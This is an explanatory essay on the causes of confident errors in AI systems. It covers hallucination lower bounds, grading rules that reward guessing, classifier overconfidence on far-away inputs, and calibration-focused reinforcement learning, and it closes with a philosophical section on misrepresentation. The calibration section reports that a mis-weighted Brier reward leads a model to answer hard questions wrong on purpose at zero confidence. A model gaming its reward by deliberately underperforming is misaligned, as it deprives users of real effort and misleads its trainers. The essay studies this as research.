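Confident errors have several unrelated causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. A language model may never have seen the fact it needs, and its training may have taught it to guess. An image classifier may be given a picture unlike anything in its training data. A system may treat its own earlier output as evidence, or recognise a name without having learned the fact it is asked for. The most direct remedy is to reward a model in training for accurate confidence, which has worked well on familiar questions and less well on new ones.

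### Facts that follow no pattern

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This produces a base model, which companies then train further to follow instructions and answer questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that a base model would make factual errors even if every sentence in the collection were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a revised proof in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

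The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a program has to sort a mixture of statements, half of them true and half random errors. Any language model can do this job if the program counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The two error rates are then linked:

$$\text{writing errors} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{sorting errors} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

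$|V|$ is the number of valid statements. For birthdays the fraction is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between how often statements above the cut-off appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because otherwise scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would improve the model's predictions.

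Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones unless it has seen them. Alan Turing found that the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This would hold even if the model had memorised every birthday that appeared once, because the errors would come from birthdays it never saw.

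For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of those examples whose fact appears only once, and $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With $s = 0.2$, 100 million examples and $\delta = 0$, the error rate for birthdays is at least 18 per cent. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9 and the bound is negative, so any error rate satisfies it.

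This explains a base model's errors but not its confidence in them. A model with no information about someone's birthday should spread its probability over all the dates, with less than 0.3 per cent on each. Its answer will usually be wrong and will change from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek-V3's three answers did. Falsehoods in the training text are a more likely source of confident errors, since a model trained on many repetitions of the same misconception will repeat it with high probability. The researchers mention this cause but leave it out of their proof.

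Some errors don't fit the argument well. Language models are notorious for inventing references, yet people usually mention a book or article in many places, so few references should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict a lower bound, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. DeepSeek-V3 was also wrong in all ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering two or three instead of one, probably because it reads the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) and not as letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

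The proof also doesn't show that errors are inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. The theorem implies that such a program must have a large $\delta$, which Kalai and colleagues describe as poor calibration, but this measure compares a model's output with its training text, not its confidence with its accuracy. If a model declines every unfamiliar birthday question, its output no longer resembles its training text, but its confidence in the answers it gives can still be perfectly calibrated.

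### Tests that reward guessing

Training after the base stage could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage that answer. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews ten popular tests, and nine of them use this kind of grading. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini under this grading, even though o4-mini gets more than three-quarters of its answers wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

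The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. A model with a probability $q$ of being right can expect to score

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $q$ is above $t$, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. At $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a mistake is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right then loses 0.6 points on average by guessing, whereas with no penalty it gains 0.6.

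| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t=0$) | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.80 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

School examinations, including earlier versions of the SAT, have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. They also want the penalties in the main tests that companies compete on, because separate tests for hallucination get little attention.

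In a test of how scoring affects the choice between systems, four leading models answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice, and "I don't know" replaced its answer if the two disagreed. For GPT-5, this reduced right answers from 49 to 42 per cent of the questions and wrong ones from about 44 to about 14 per cent. Most users would probably call that an improvement, but it lowers GPT-5's score on an accuracy leaderboard. If each mistake instead loses 1 point, the safeguard raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, and it also raises the scores of the other three models.

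Mentioning the 1-point penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 even without the safeguard. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models were so overconfident without the safeguard that they scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. The safeguard, like other checks for disagreement, misses errors that a model repeats.

The researchers concede that real users seldom state a penalty. A more serious objection is that their experiment shows only which system a better test would favour. It doesn't show that accuracy tests made today's models overconfident, or that new tests would change how companies train them. In its web summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that tests don't directly cause hallucinations but argues that they set the wrong incentives.

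A reward for guessing also explains only why a model answers at all, not why it reports 98 per cent confidence. If training penalises a mistake at 98 per cent confidence no more than one at 20 per cent, nothing in the training corrects the stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. With a reward only for right answers, the model got 63 per cent of its questions right, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100 per cent confidence every time would have the same calibration error and AUROC.

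In this case the training didn't create the overconfidence, because the base model's calibration error was even higher, at 0.53. In GPT-4, reinforcement learning does seem to have made calibration worse. OpenAI found that the model's probabilities for multiple-choice options were well calibrated before the later training and much less so afterward.

### Inputs far from the training data

An image classifier can be confident about a picture that belongs to none of its categories. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this follows from the design of a large class of networks.

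A ReLU is a component that passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every category's score is a linear function of the input. Take any picture, as a list of pixel values $x$, and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions have straight edges and no dents, so the input can't return to one it has left. After a finite number of crossings, it stays in the same region for good, and the score of category $k$ is

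$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. Unless two categories happen to have the same slope, the gap between the leading score and each of the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$. With two categories and a gap of $g$, softmax gives the leader a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

A gap of 4 gives a confidence of 0.982, and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997. For almost any starting picture, the confidence approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows, even though the input resembles the training data less and less.

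Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so images can't be scaled forever and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. To see what happens in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, was 99.9 per cent confident. The median factor was only 8.1. When they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, the classifier still had more than 95 per cent confidence in 99.9 per cent of the images. On ordinary photographs of house numbers, which fit none of its ten categories, its confidence averaged 0.80, not far below the 0.95 on its own test photographs.

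Temperature scaling is a common way to correct an overconfident classifier. After training, someone finds the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples the classifier hasn't seen, then divides all later scores by it. With two classes, a temperature of 2 reduces a gap of 4 between their scores to 2, and the confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.881. Such answers are now calibrated if about 88 per cent of them are right.

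But temperature scaling lowers the confidence of both right and wrong answers. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a house number both produce a gap of 4, both end up at 0.881. With two categories, it never changes how the system ranks answers by confidence, so, like Grimbly's correction in the African-language tests, it can't single out the wrong ones. It also doesn't stop confidence from growing with distance. At a temperature of 2, a gap of 8 gives 0.982 again, so an input only has to be further away to get the same confidence as before.

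Hein and colleagues had more success when they changed the training. They made half of each batch of training images noise and trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over all categories on those images. They also searched near each noise image for the version that made the network most confident, and trained on that. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.263, and its error rate on the CIFAR-10 test photographs did not rise (8.87 per cent before, 8.44 after).

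The treatment made the network less confident about noise and house numbers, but not about pictures that resembled the training data. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other animals and objects, average confidence was 0.764 both before and after. The theorem still held, although noise now had to be scaled up by a median factor of 45, instead of 8, to make the network 99.9 per cent confident.

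Changing a network's design can prevent overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues show that if a network's scores depend on how close an input is to the training examples, the network divides its confidence almost evenly among the categories when the input is far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a category to the usual network for inputs that belong to none of the others. It proves that this category comes to dominate as the input moves away from the training data, so the original categories can't reach arbitrarily high confidence there. This doesn't guarantee low confidence on the unfamiliar animal, which may be close to the training data.

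None of this carries over directly to language models, because their input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which cannot be multiplied by a factor such as eight.

### Taking one's own output as evidence

Some systems learn to predict what a person will do and then have to act in that person's place. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can make a system certain of something it has no evidence for.

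In one example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many recordings of the expert, but the recordings don't include the information the expert had. In every recording, the box the expert opens contains the prize.

The model makes good predictions as long as the expert chooses the actions. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2 of containing the prize. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly gives the prize a probability of 1, because the expert knows where it is.

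Now the model has to choose for itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then treats its own choice $a$ as it would treat the expert's, it calculates the probability that the prize's location $\theta$ is box 1 as

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0} = 1$$

and predicts the prize with probability 1. Had it picked box 2, it would have been equally certain about box 2. The right figure is 1/2 in both cases. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, but it requires no motive of the kind that drives biased reasoning. The model doesn't prefer either box and has only applied a rule that works for someone else's choices.

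The rule fails because in the recordings the location of the prize caused the choice, and the model's random pick has no such cause. The correction is to treat the model's action as an intervention from outside, which statisticians write as $do(a)$. An intervention tells the model nothing about what came before it, so the location keeps its original probability:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a=1)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a=1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

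The two methods also differ if the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. Under the mistaken rule, this had a probability of zero, so the usual formula for updating fails, as it does whenever a strict certainty turns out to be false. Under the corrected rule, which treats the result of an action as evidence but not the action itself, finding the frog shows that the prize is in box 2.

The error is smaller if the expert is fallible. If the expert opens the right box 90 per cent of the time, the deluded model assigns a 90 per cent probability to finding the prize, when its actual chance is 50 per cent.

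Applying the correction requires knowing what causes what. If the host put the prize in whichever box the player named, the choice would determine the location, and the ordinary calculation would be right. Recordings of the expert alone may not show whether the choice caused the location or the location caused the choice. The problem also disappears if the model has the same information as the expert, since its choice then adds no information. For other cases, Ortega and colleagues propose training the model on counterfactual errors as well as factual ones, correcting it by what the expert would have done as well as by what the expert did. This requires an expert who is available to say what they would have done.

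Confidence figures for language models that reason in writing carry a similar risk. The written reasoning usually settles the final answer before the model gives it, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities whether or not the reasoning was sound. Damani and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.36 for these probabilities. They are valid predictions of the next words, but they depend on text the model itself wrote, so they should not be read as the probability that the answer is true.

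### Familiar names

Recognising the subject of a question can also lead a model to answer when it should have declined. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how this happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

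One group of features, active by default when a user asks a question, leads the model to reply that it can't answer. Other features respond to familiar people and things, and they suppress the first group. When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, these features switched off the refusal and the model answered "basketball". With the invented name Michael Batkin, the refusal stayed on, and the model replied that it couldn't find such a person.

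A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it was asked for. When researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it recognised his name but gave a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the model's refusal, even though the model couldn't connect him with the right paper.

The researchers confirmed part of this mechanism by changing the model's activity directly. When they strengthened the features for a known answer in the question about Michael Batkin, the model answered that he played chess. This is good evidence that the features help determine whether the model answers, but it doesn't show that they control how confident the model is in its answer.

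Weakening the same features to reduce confident errors would presumably also make the model decline questions about Michael Jordan. A better remedy would have to check for the particular fact and not just the name. The researchers' method of analysis is laborious, and it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

The remedies so far each deal with one cause. Another approach is to have the model state its confidence with every answer and to reward it for getting both right. Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward. With $c = 1$ for a right answer, $c = 0$ for a wrong one and a stated confidence of $q$, the reward is

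$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model with probability $p$ of being right does best by stating a confidence of $q = p$. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, its expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The first term is essential because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns a perfect Brier score. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with the Brier penalty alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their question sets.

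A small error in weighting the two terms is harder to notice. If the Brier penalty has twice the weight of the reward for correctness, a model that tries to answer and reports its true chance of being right, $p$, has an expected reward of $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below a half. At a 30 per cent chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.12, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Training should therefore lead the model to answer hard questions wrong on purpose while still trying on easy ones.

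Tan and colleagues found roughly this pattern on questions about passages from which they had removed some of the relevant paragraphs. With the double penalty, accuracy on the hardest questions was 10 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for a model rewarded only for right answers. On the easiest questions it was 53 per cent, compared with 63. Some of the answers were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. The single penalty didn't cause a similar drop, and accuracy on the hardest questions was 20 per cent. On one set of mathematics problems, the double penalty left accuracy almost unchanged, but on another accuracy collapsed completely.

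Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions of the same type, then tested it on new questions like these and on six unrelated sets.

| Reward | Accuracy, same type | Calibration error, same type | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

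On familiar questions, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error with very little loss of accuracy. Part of the gain came from having the model write an analysis of its doubts before it gave a confidence score. Without the analysis, the model trained with the new reward had a calibration error of 0.09. But when the model trained only for right answers wrote the same analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

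Discrimination improved less than calibration, with an AUROC of only 0.69 on familiar questions. On the other sets, the calibration error of 0.21 was less than half that of ordinary training but still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. When the researchers sampled several answers to one question and added up the average confidence of each different answer, the total on unfamiliar sets often exceeded 100 per cent, although at most one of the answers could be right. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that on unfamiliar subjects, trained self-assessment mostly tracks how consistent a model is.

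A model can also learn to decline to answer without stating its confidence as a number. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried the penalty rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests. They put a different threshold $t$ in each training question, stated the penalty for a wrong answer, $t/(1-t)$, and rewarded the model accordingly. This failed, as the model declined about as often whatever the threshold and declined too much even when mistakes carried no penalty.

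They then had the model state a confidence $q$ and let a simple program decide: answer if $q$ is at least $t$, and decline otherwise. On an equivalent scale, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and declining earns $2t - 1$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns

$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2$$

and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. These are exactly the rewards in Damani and colleagues' formula. A model that earns the most under that formula would therefore also do best, on average, for users with every possible tolerance for mistakes.

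Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured how much its ratio of right to wrong answers improved when it could decline to answer. On a set of hard problems, the logarithm of the ratio rose by 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio more than doubled for the small model and rose by about a quarter for GPT-5. The measure compares each model only with itself, so it doesn't show which was more accurate. On factual questions, which the small model's training hadn't covered, its calibration error was about the same as Grok 4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although it was far less accurate.

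Wu and colleagues blamed the failure of their first method on the difficulty of learning so many thresholds at once. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, reproduced the failure and found a simpler explanation. The training method samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. In a group with two right answers and two wrong ones, a penalty of 3 gives rewards of 1 and −3. The average is −1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the right answers end up with +1 and the wrong ones with −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the results are again +1 and −1. The division removed the difference between a small penalty and a large one. Some of that difference remained only in groups that contained right answers,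 wrong answers and refusals, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues left out the division, so the wrong answers in the example get −2 with the smaller penalty and −5 with the larger one. But without the division, penalties near $t = 1$ are so large that they can dominate training. They therefore gradually scaled down all the rewards for high thresholds during training. Scaling the reward and the penalty by the same factor doesn't change when answering is the better choice.

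A single 4-billion-parameter model then learned to follow the threshold in the question. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, averaged over eight tests, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. If a user asks this model for 90 per cent accuracy, about 19 of every hundred answers it gives will be wrong, instead of the ten the user allowed. The training used no thresholds above 0.9, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to a demand for near-certainty.

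## What makes an internal state capable of being false

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and a map of Canberra is about Canberra. Despite its name, the property has no special link with intending to do something. Only things with this property can be false, so a pebble, which is about nothing, can't be. Before anyone can call a network's internal state false, they have to show what it stands for.

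An internal state misrepresents the world when the world is not as the state represents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The brain state is directed at the paper, but its content is "cat", and the error is the mismatch between the two. There would be no mismatch if the state had no content, or if its content were "cat or paper".

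For a classifier itself to be in a false state, the state would need content that doesn't depend on how anyone reads it. Some things have meaning only because people have agreed on it, as a red octagon means "stop" to drivers. An engineer can likewise name a classifier's output "dog", and users can then call the output wrong when the picture shows a wolf, but they are judging it by the meaning the engineer assigned.

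### The disjunction problem

Suppose a classifier has an internal state that switches on for pictures of dogs. On the simplest theory, the state means "dog" because dogs cause it. Fred Dretske developed a theory of this kind in 1981, based on the information a state carries about its causes.

Suppose pictures of dogs switch on an internal state in a learned system, and a picture of a wolf in poor light switches it on too. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "dog or wolf", and it is right about the wolf picture. Any further mistake would widen the meaning in the same way, so the state could never be false. Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem.

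If 98 per cent of the pictures that switch an internal state on show dogs and 2 per cent show wolves, the state could be a dog detector that is wrong 2 per cent of the time or a perfect detector of dogs and certain wolves. More data would not settle which it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces this problem to a difference between two kinds of meaning. Smoke means fire only if there is a fire, so smoke can't be false. The sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she is ill, so it can be false. Causes and correlations supply only the first kind of meaning, so they can't by themselves explain how an internal state could be false.

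One reply is that only causes operating under normal conditions, such as good light, determine what a state means. But a classifier may mistake a wolf for a dog even in a sharp photograph. And even if the state means "dog" in good light, this doesn't explain why it keeps that meaning in bad light, where wolves also trigger it.

Fodor's own solution was that wolves trigger the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, wolves would stop too, whereas someone could teach the classifier to exclude wolves without affecting its response to dogs. This gives the right answer for wolves, but it has trouble with causes that don't depend on dogs. Adams and Aizawa objected in 1994 that an electrode can make brain cells fire whether or not dogs can. A similar problem arises with classifiers. Hein and colleagues could make one almost certain of its answer by amplifying random noise.

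### What a state is for

The function of a heart is to pump blood, even when it has stopped. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is a by-product, since animals with hearts survived because of the pumping. Teleosemantics extends this idea to meaning, holding that a state means what it has the function of indicating and misrepresents when it fails at that function.

In Dretske's later work, a state gets its function from learning. An animal has an internal state that occurs when some condition holds, and conditioning links the state to a movement because the state indicates that condition. In the philosopher Stich's summary, indicating the condition is now the state's function, which makes the state a belief "or at least a proto-belief". Similarly, training links the classifier's state to the output "dog" because the state indicates dogs in the training pictures, so a wolf that later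 triggers the state causes an error.

Fodor objected that a wolf shown just before the end of training would also have switched the state on, so the learner may have learned "dog or wolf". Appealing to the fact that the teacher had only dogs in mind would be circular, because the theory was supposed to explain how anything, including the teacher's thoughts, can be about something. Fodor also doubted that there is a clear point at which learning stops.

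The claim that a state can be false is easier to defend for the classifier than for the animal, because the classifier's training has a definite last step and we can work out how a wolf picture would have changed the weights before then. If the picture had been labelled "wolf", the error would have been large and the training program would have adjusted the weights to weaken the "dog" response. The state's function therefore excludes wolves even if the training set contained none. But this defence depends on the labels. If the people who labelled the pictures also mistook wolves for dogs, training would have strengthened the response, and the state's function might be to indicate what those people call dogs.

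In Ruth Millikan's version, a signal's meaning depends on what uses the signal. Some monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. According to *Teleosemantics*, a chapter that applies her analysis, a call is true when the listeners' response would be appropriate. Suppose our classifier opens a gate to a sheep pasture, and its makers kept the version that admitted only sheepdogs. If it opens the gate for a wolf, the response is inappropriate, so the state is false. If a classifier only prints labels, its only users are the people who read them, and the meaning may again be theirs.

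A state's function can also be too vague to settle what the state represents. Suppose rabbits have neurons that fire at the sight of a dog and make them freeze. Natural selection might have favoured these neurons for detecting dogs or for detecting things that look like dogs, and both descriptions are consistent with which rabbits survived. Millikan and Karen Neander reply that the function is to detect dogs, because dogs eat rabbits and look-alikes don't. But by that reasoning the neurons might mean "predator" instead of "dog". *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a near-consensus that nobody has found a convincing solution. The classifier's state might likewise have the function of indicating a texture common in photographs of dogs, in which case the state is correct if the wolf has that texture.

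### Inference and action

Other theories explain a state's meaning by what it does. In conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from its connections with other concepts. A person who takes an animal for a dog expects it to bark and perhaps to have an owner, while someone who takes it for a wolf expects neither. The classifier's state only leads to a label, so it has hardly any role that could make it mean "dog" rather than "dog or wolf".

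A comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpreting neural networks, suggests that a "horse" state that switches on for a cow at night is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a torch would reveal. By this test, a robot that used our classifier to predict whether an animal would fetch a stick could be wrong about the wolf. But a prediction also has to be about something, so the same question arises about the prediction.

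Language models have far richer connections between their states than a classifier does. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites Piantadosi and Hill's argument that models can learn conceptual roles from text, since "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful without referring to clear objects in the world. But if a state's meaning depends on all the connections between states, changing any connection may change every meaning. It is also unclear how these connections could determine which states are true. Ned Block's original account of conceptual roles required links to perception and action, which a text-only model does not straightforwardly have.

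*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) accepts the consequence that truth is internal to the practice of using language. On this view, hallucination is expected from a system that isn't guaranteed to represent the world. A confident error would then be a statement that competent speakers have reason to reject, rather than an internal representation that fails to match what it represents.

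### Whether training is the right kind of selection

If a theory is meant to explain how meaning first arose, the selection that gives a state its function can't depend on anyone's intentions. That selection doesn't have to be biological evolution, and different versions of teleosemantics allow for conditioning or for the brain keeping some neural connections over others. Training a network is most like these two processes. The program calculates an error and changes the weights to reduce it, which doesn't require any understanding of what a state means.

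People choose a machine's data and goal, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that its states can still be meaningful. Most of us know about enriched uranium only from other people, yet our thoughts are about uranium. The machine's states must have content of their own, but they can acquire it through people.

A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary on the Brains Blog objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers for successful behaviour. If tuning is enough for content, a thermostat might have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this more easily than most, because they hold that a system can have content without having a mind or understanding anything.

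A theory that bases meaning on a history of selection also has the odd consequence that physically identical systems can differ in what their states mean. Philosophers illustrate this with Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a man, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* deals with the intuition that the duplicate has contentful thoughts, although he has no history of selection. Similarly, a random number generator could happen to produce the weights of a trained model. The resulting network would give the same wrong answers with the same confidence, but on a selection theory none of its states would misrepresent anything. On such a theory, nobody could find out what a network's states mean from its weights without also knowing how it came to have them.

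### Text or the world

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney" with near-certainty. The model learned to predict text in pretraining, so if people often write that Sydney is the capital, an internal state that stands for "the next word is probably Sydney" may be accurate. The answer would then be false even though nothing inside the model is. A state about text is false only if it is wrong about text, for example if people nearly always write "Canberra" there.

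*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) uses teleosemantics to argue against the claim that language models represent the world, on the grounds that the models' selection history is of the wrong kind. After pretraining, a model's states represent statistics about how words occur together. Fine-tuning redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of the model's answers. If the raters think Sydney is Australia's capital, the state behind that answer represents their belief correctly, and it would be false only if it differed from what people believe.

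Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that models' connection to the world derives from human raters. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to eat and escape danger, and Cojocariu thinks it loses its explanatory force when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the same kind of theory to defend the opposite conclusion. They argue that for a state to be about something in the world, it must carry information about that thing, and selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet, because people who live in the world wrote the training text, and its patterns reflect how the world is.

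The argument for the second relies mainly on fine-tuning. Suppose judges choose the more accurate of two answers, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. Training then keeps the internal states that help the model give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the facts. A model can still hallucinate, because a state can have the function of tracking a fact and fail to track it. On this view, the state behind the answer "Sydney" may be a real misrepresentation of Australia.

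The disagreement is about what fine-tuning rewards. Suppose judges assess 1,000 answers and are mistaken about ten. In the other 990 cases, the facts and the judges' beliefs coincide, so either could explain why training kept a given state. In the ten, the model is rewarded for matching the belief and penalised for matching the fact. The rabbits' case is different because a dog is dangerous whatever anyone thinks it is. This difference supports the 2026 challenge when human opinion is the only source of reward. It gives less support when the reward depends on whether a computer program runs correctly, because the judges' opinions don't affect how the program behaves. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to newer robot models, whose training rewards actions that produce a particular result in the physical world.

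They argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. There are far more descriptions than situations, so tracking the situation can be a more efficient way to predict text than memorising sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found internal states that corresponded to the pieces on the board. When they changed one of these states as if a piece had switched sides, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

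This is strong evidence that the network uses the states. It is weaker evidence that the states are about anything beyond text, because in Othello the list of moves completely determines the board. A state that tracks the board therefore also tracks a complicated property of the list. Most facts are not determined by text in this way. Sydney would not be Australia's capital however many texts said it was. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves limit this argument to certain narrow subjects.

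Internal states can also get content about the world in ways other than selection. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models' internal activity can refer to things and have truth conditions according to several leading theories, including those based on information and on shared structure. For example, a model might arrange its states for cities in a pattern that matches a map. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) replies that such a match gives the states content only if the model's success at its task depends on it. The paper holds that text-only models may have content about the world, but that this claim needs evidence.

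### Locating the false state

A model can give a false answer without being in a false internal state, even if some of its states are about the world. Millière and Buckner describe a way to check whether a false state caused an error, using grammar as an example. Suppose a sentence has a singular subject and the model continues it with a plural verb. Researchers first train a probe to detect from the model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe classifies this subject as plural, they shift the activity towards "singular" without changing anything else. If the model then produces a singular verb, a false internal state probably caused the error.

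The test depends on a theory of content. Without one, the probe shows only that an internal state affects the verb, and nothing makes "plural" the wrong value for that state.

Researchers could in principle apply the same method to the model that named the wrong gas for hydrochloric acid after a child's message about a school project. The message may have changed a state that stood for the right gas into one that stood for the wrong gas, in which case the state itself would have become false. Or the state may still have stood for the right gas while some later process produced the wrong words.

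### Whether the sentences mean anything

An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand has not made a statement about Nero. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a language model's sentences also lack literal meaning, because literal meaning requires intentions that models can't plausibly have.

In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is actually a sports bat, and everyone else assumes that this is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention determines what "bat" means here, even against the most natural interpretation. They extend the argument to all words, since only convention connects a sound or a mark with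 a meaning, and the speaker's intention determines which convention applies. "Boot", for example, can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada.

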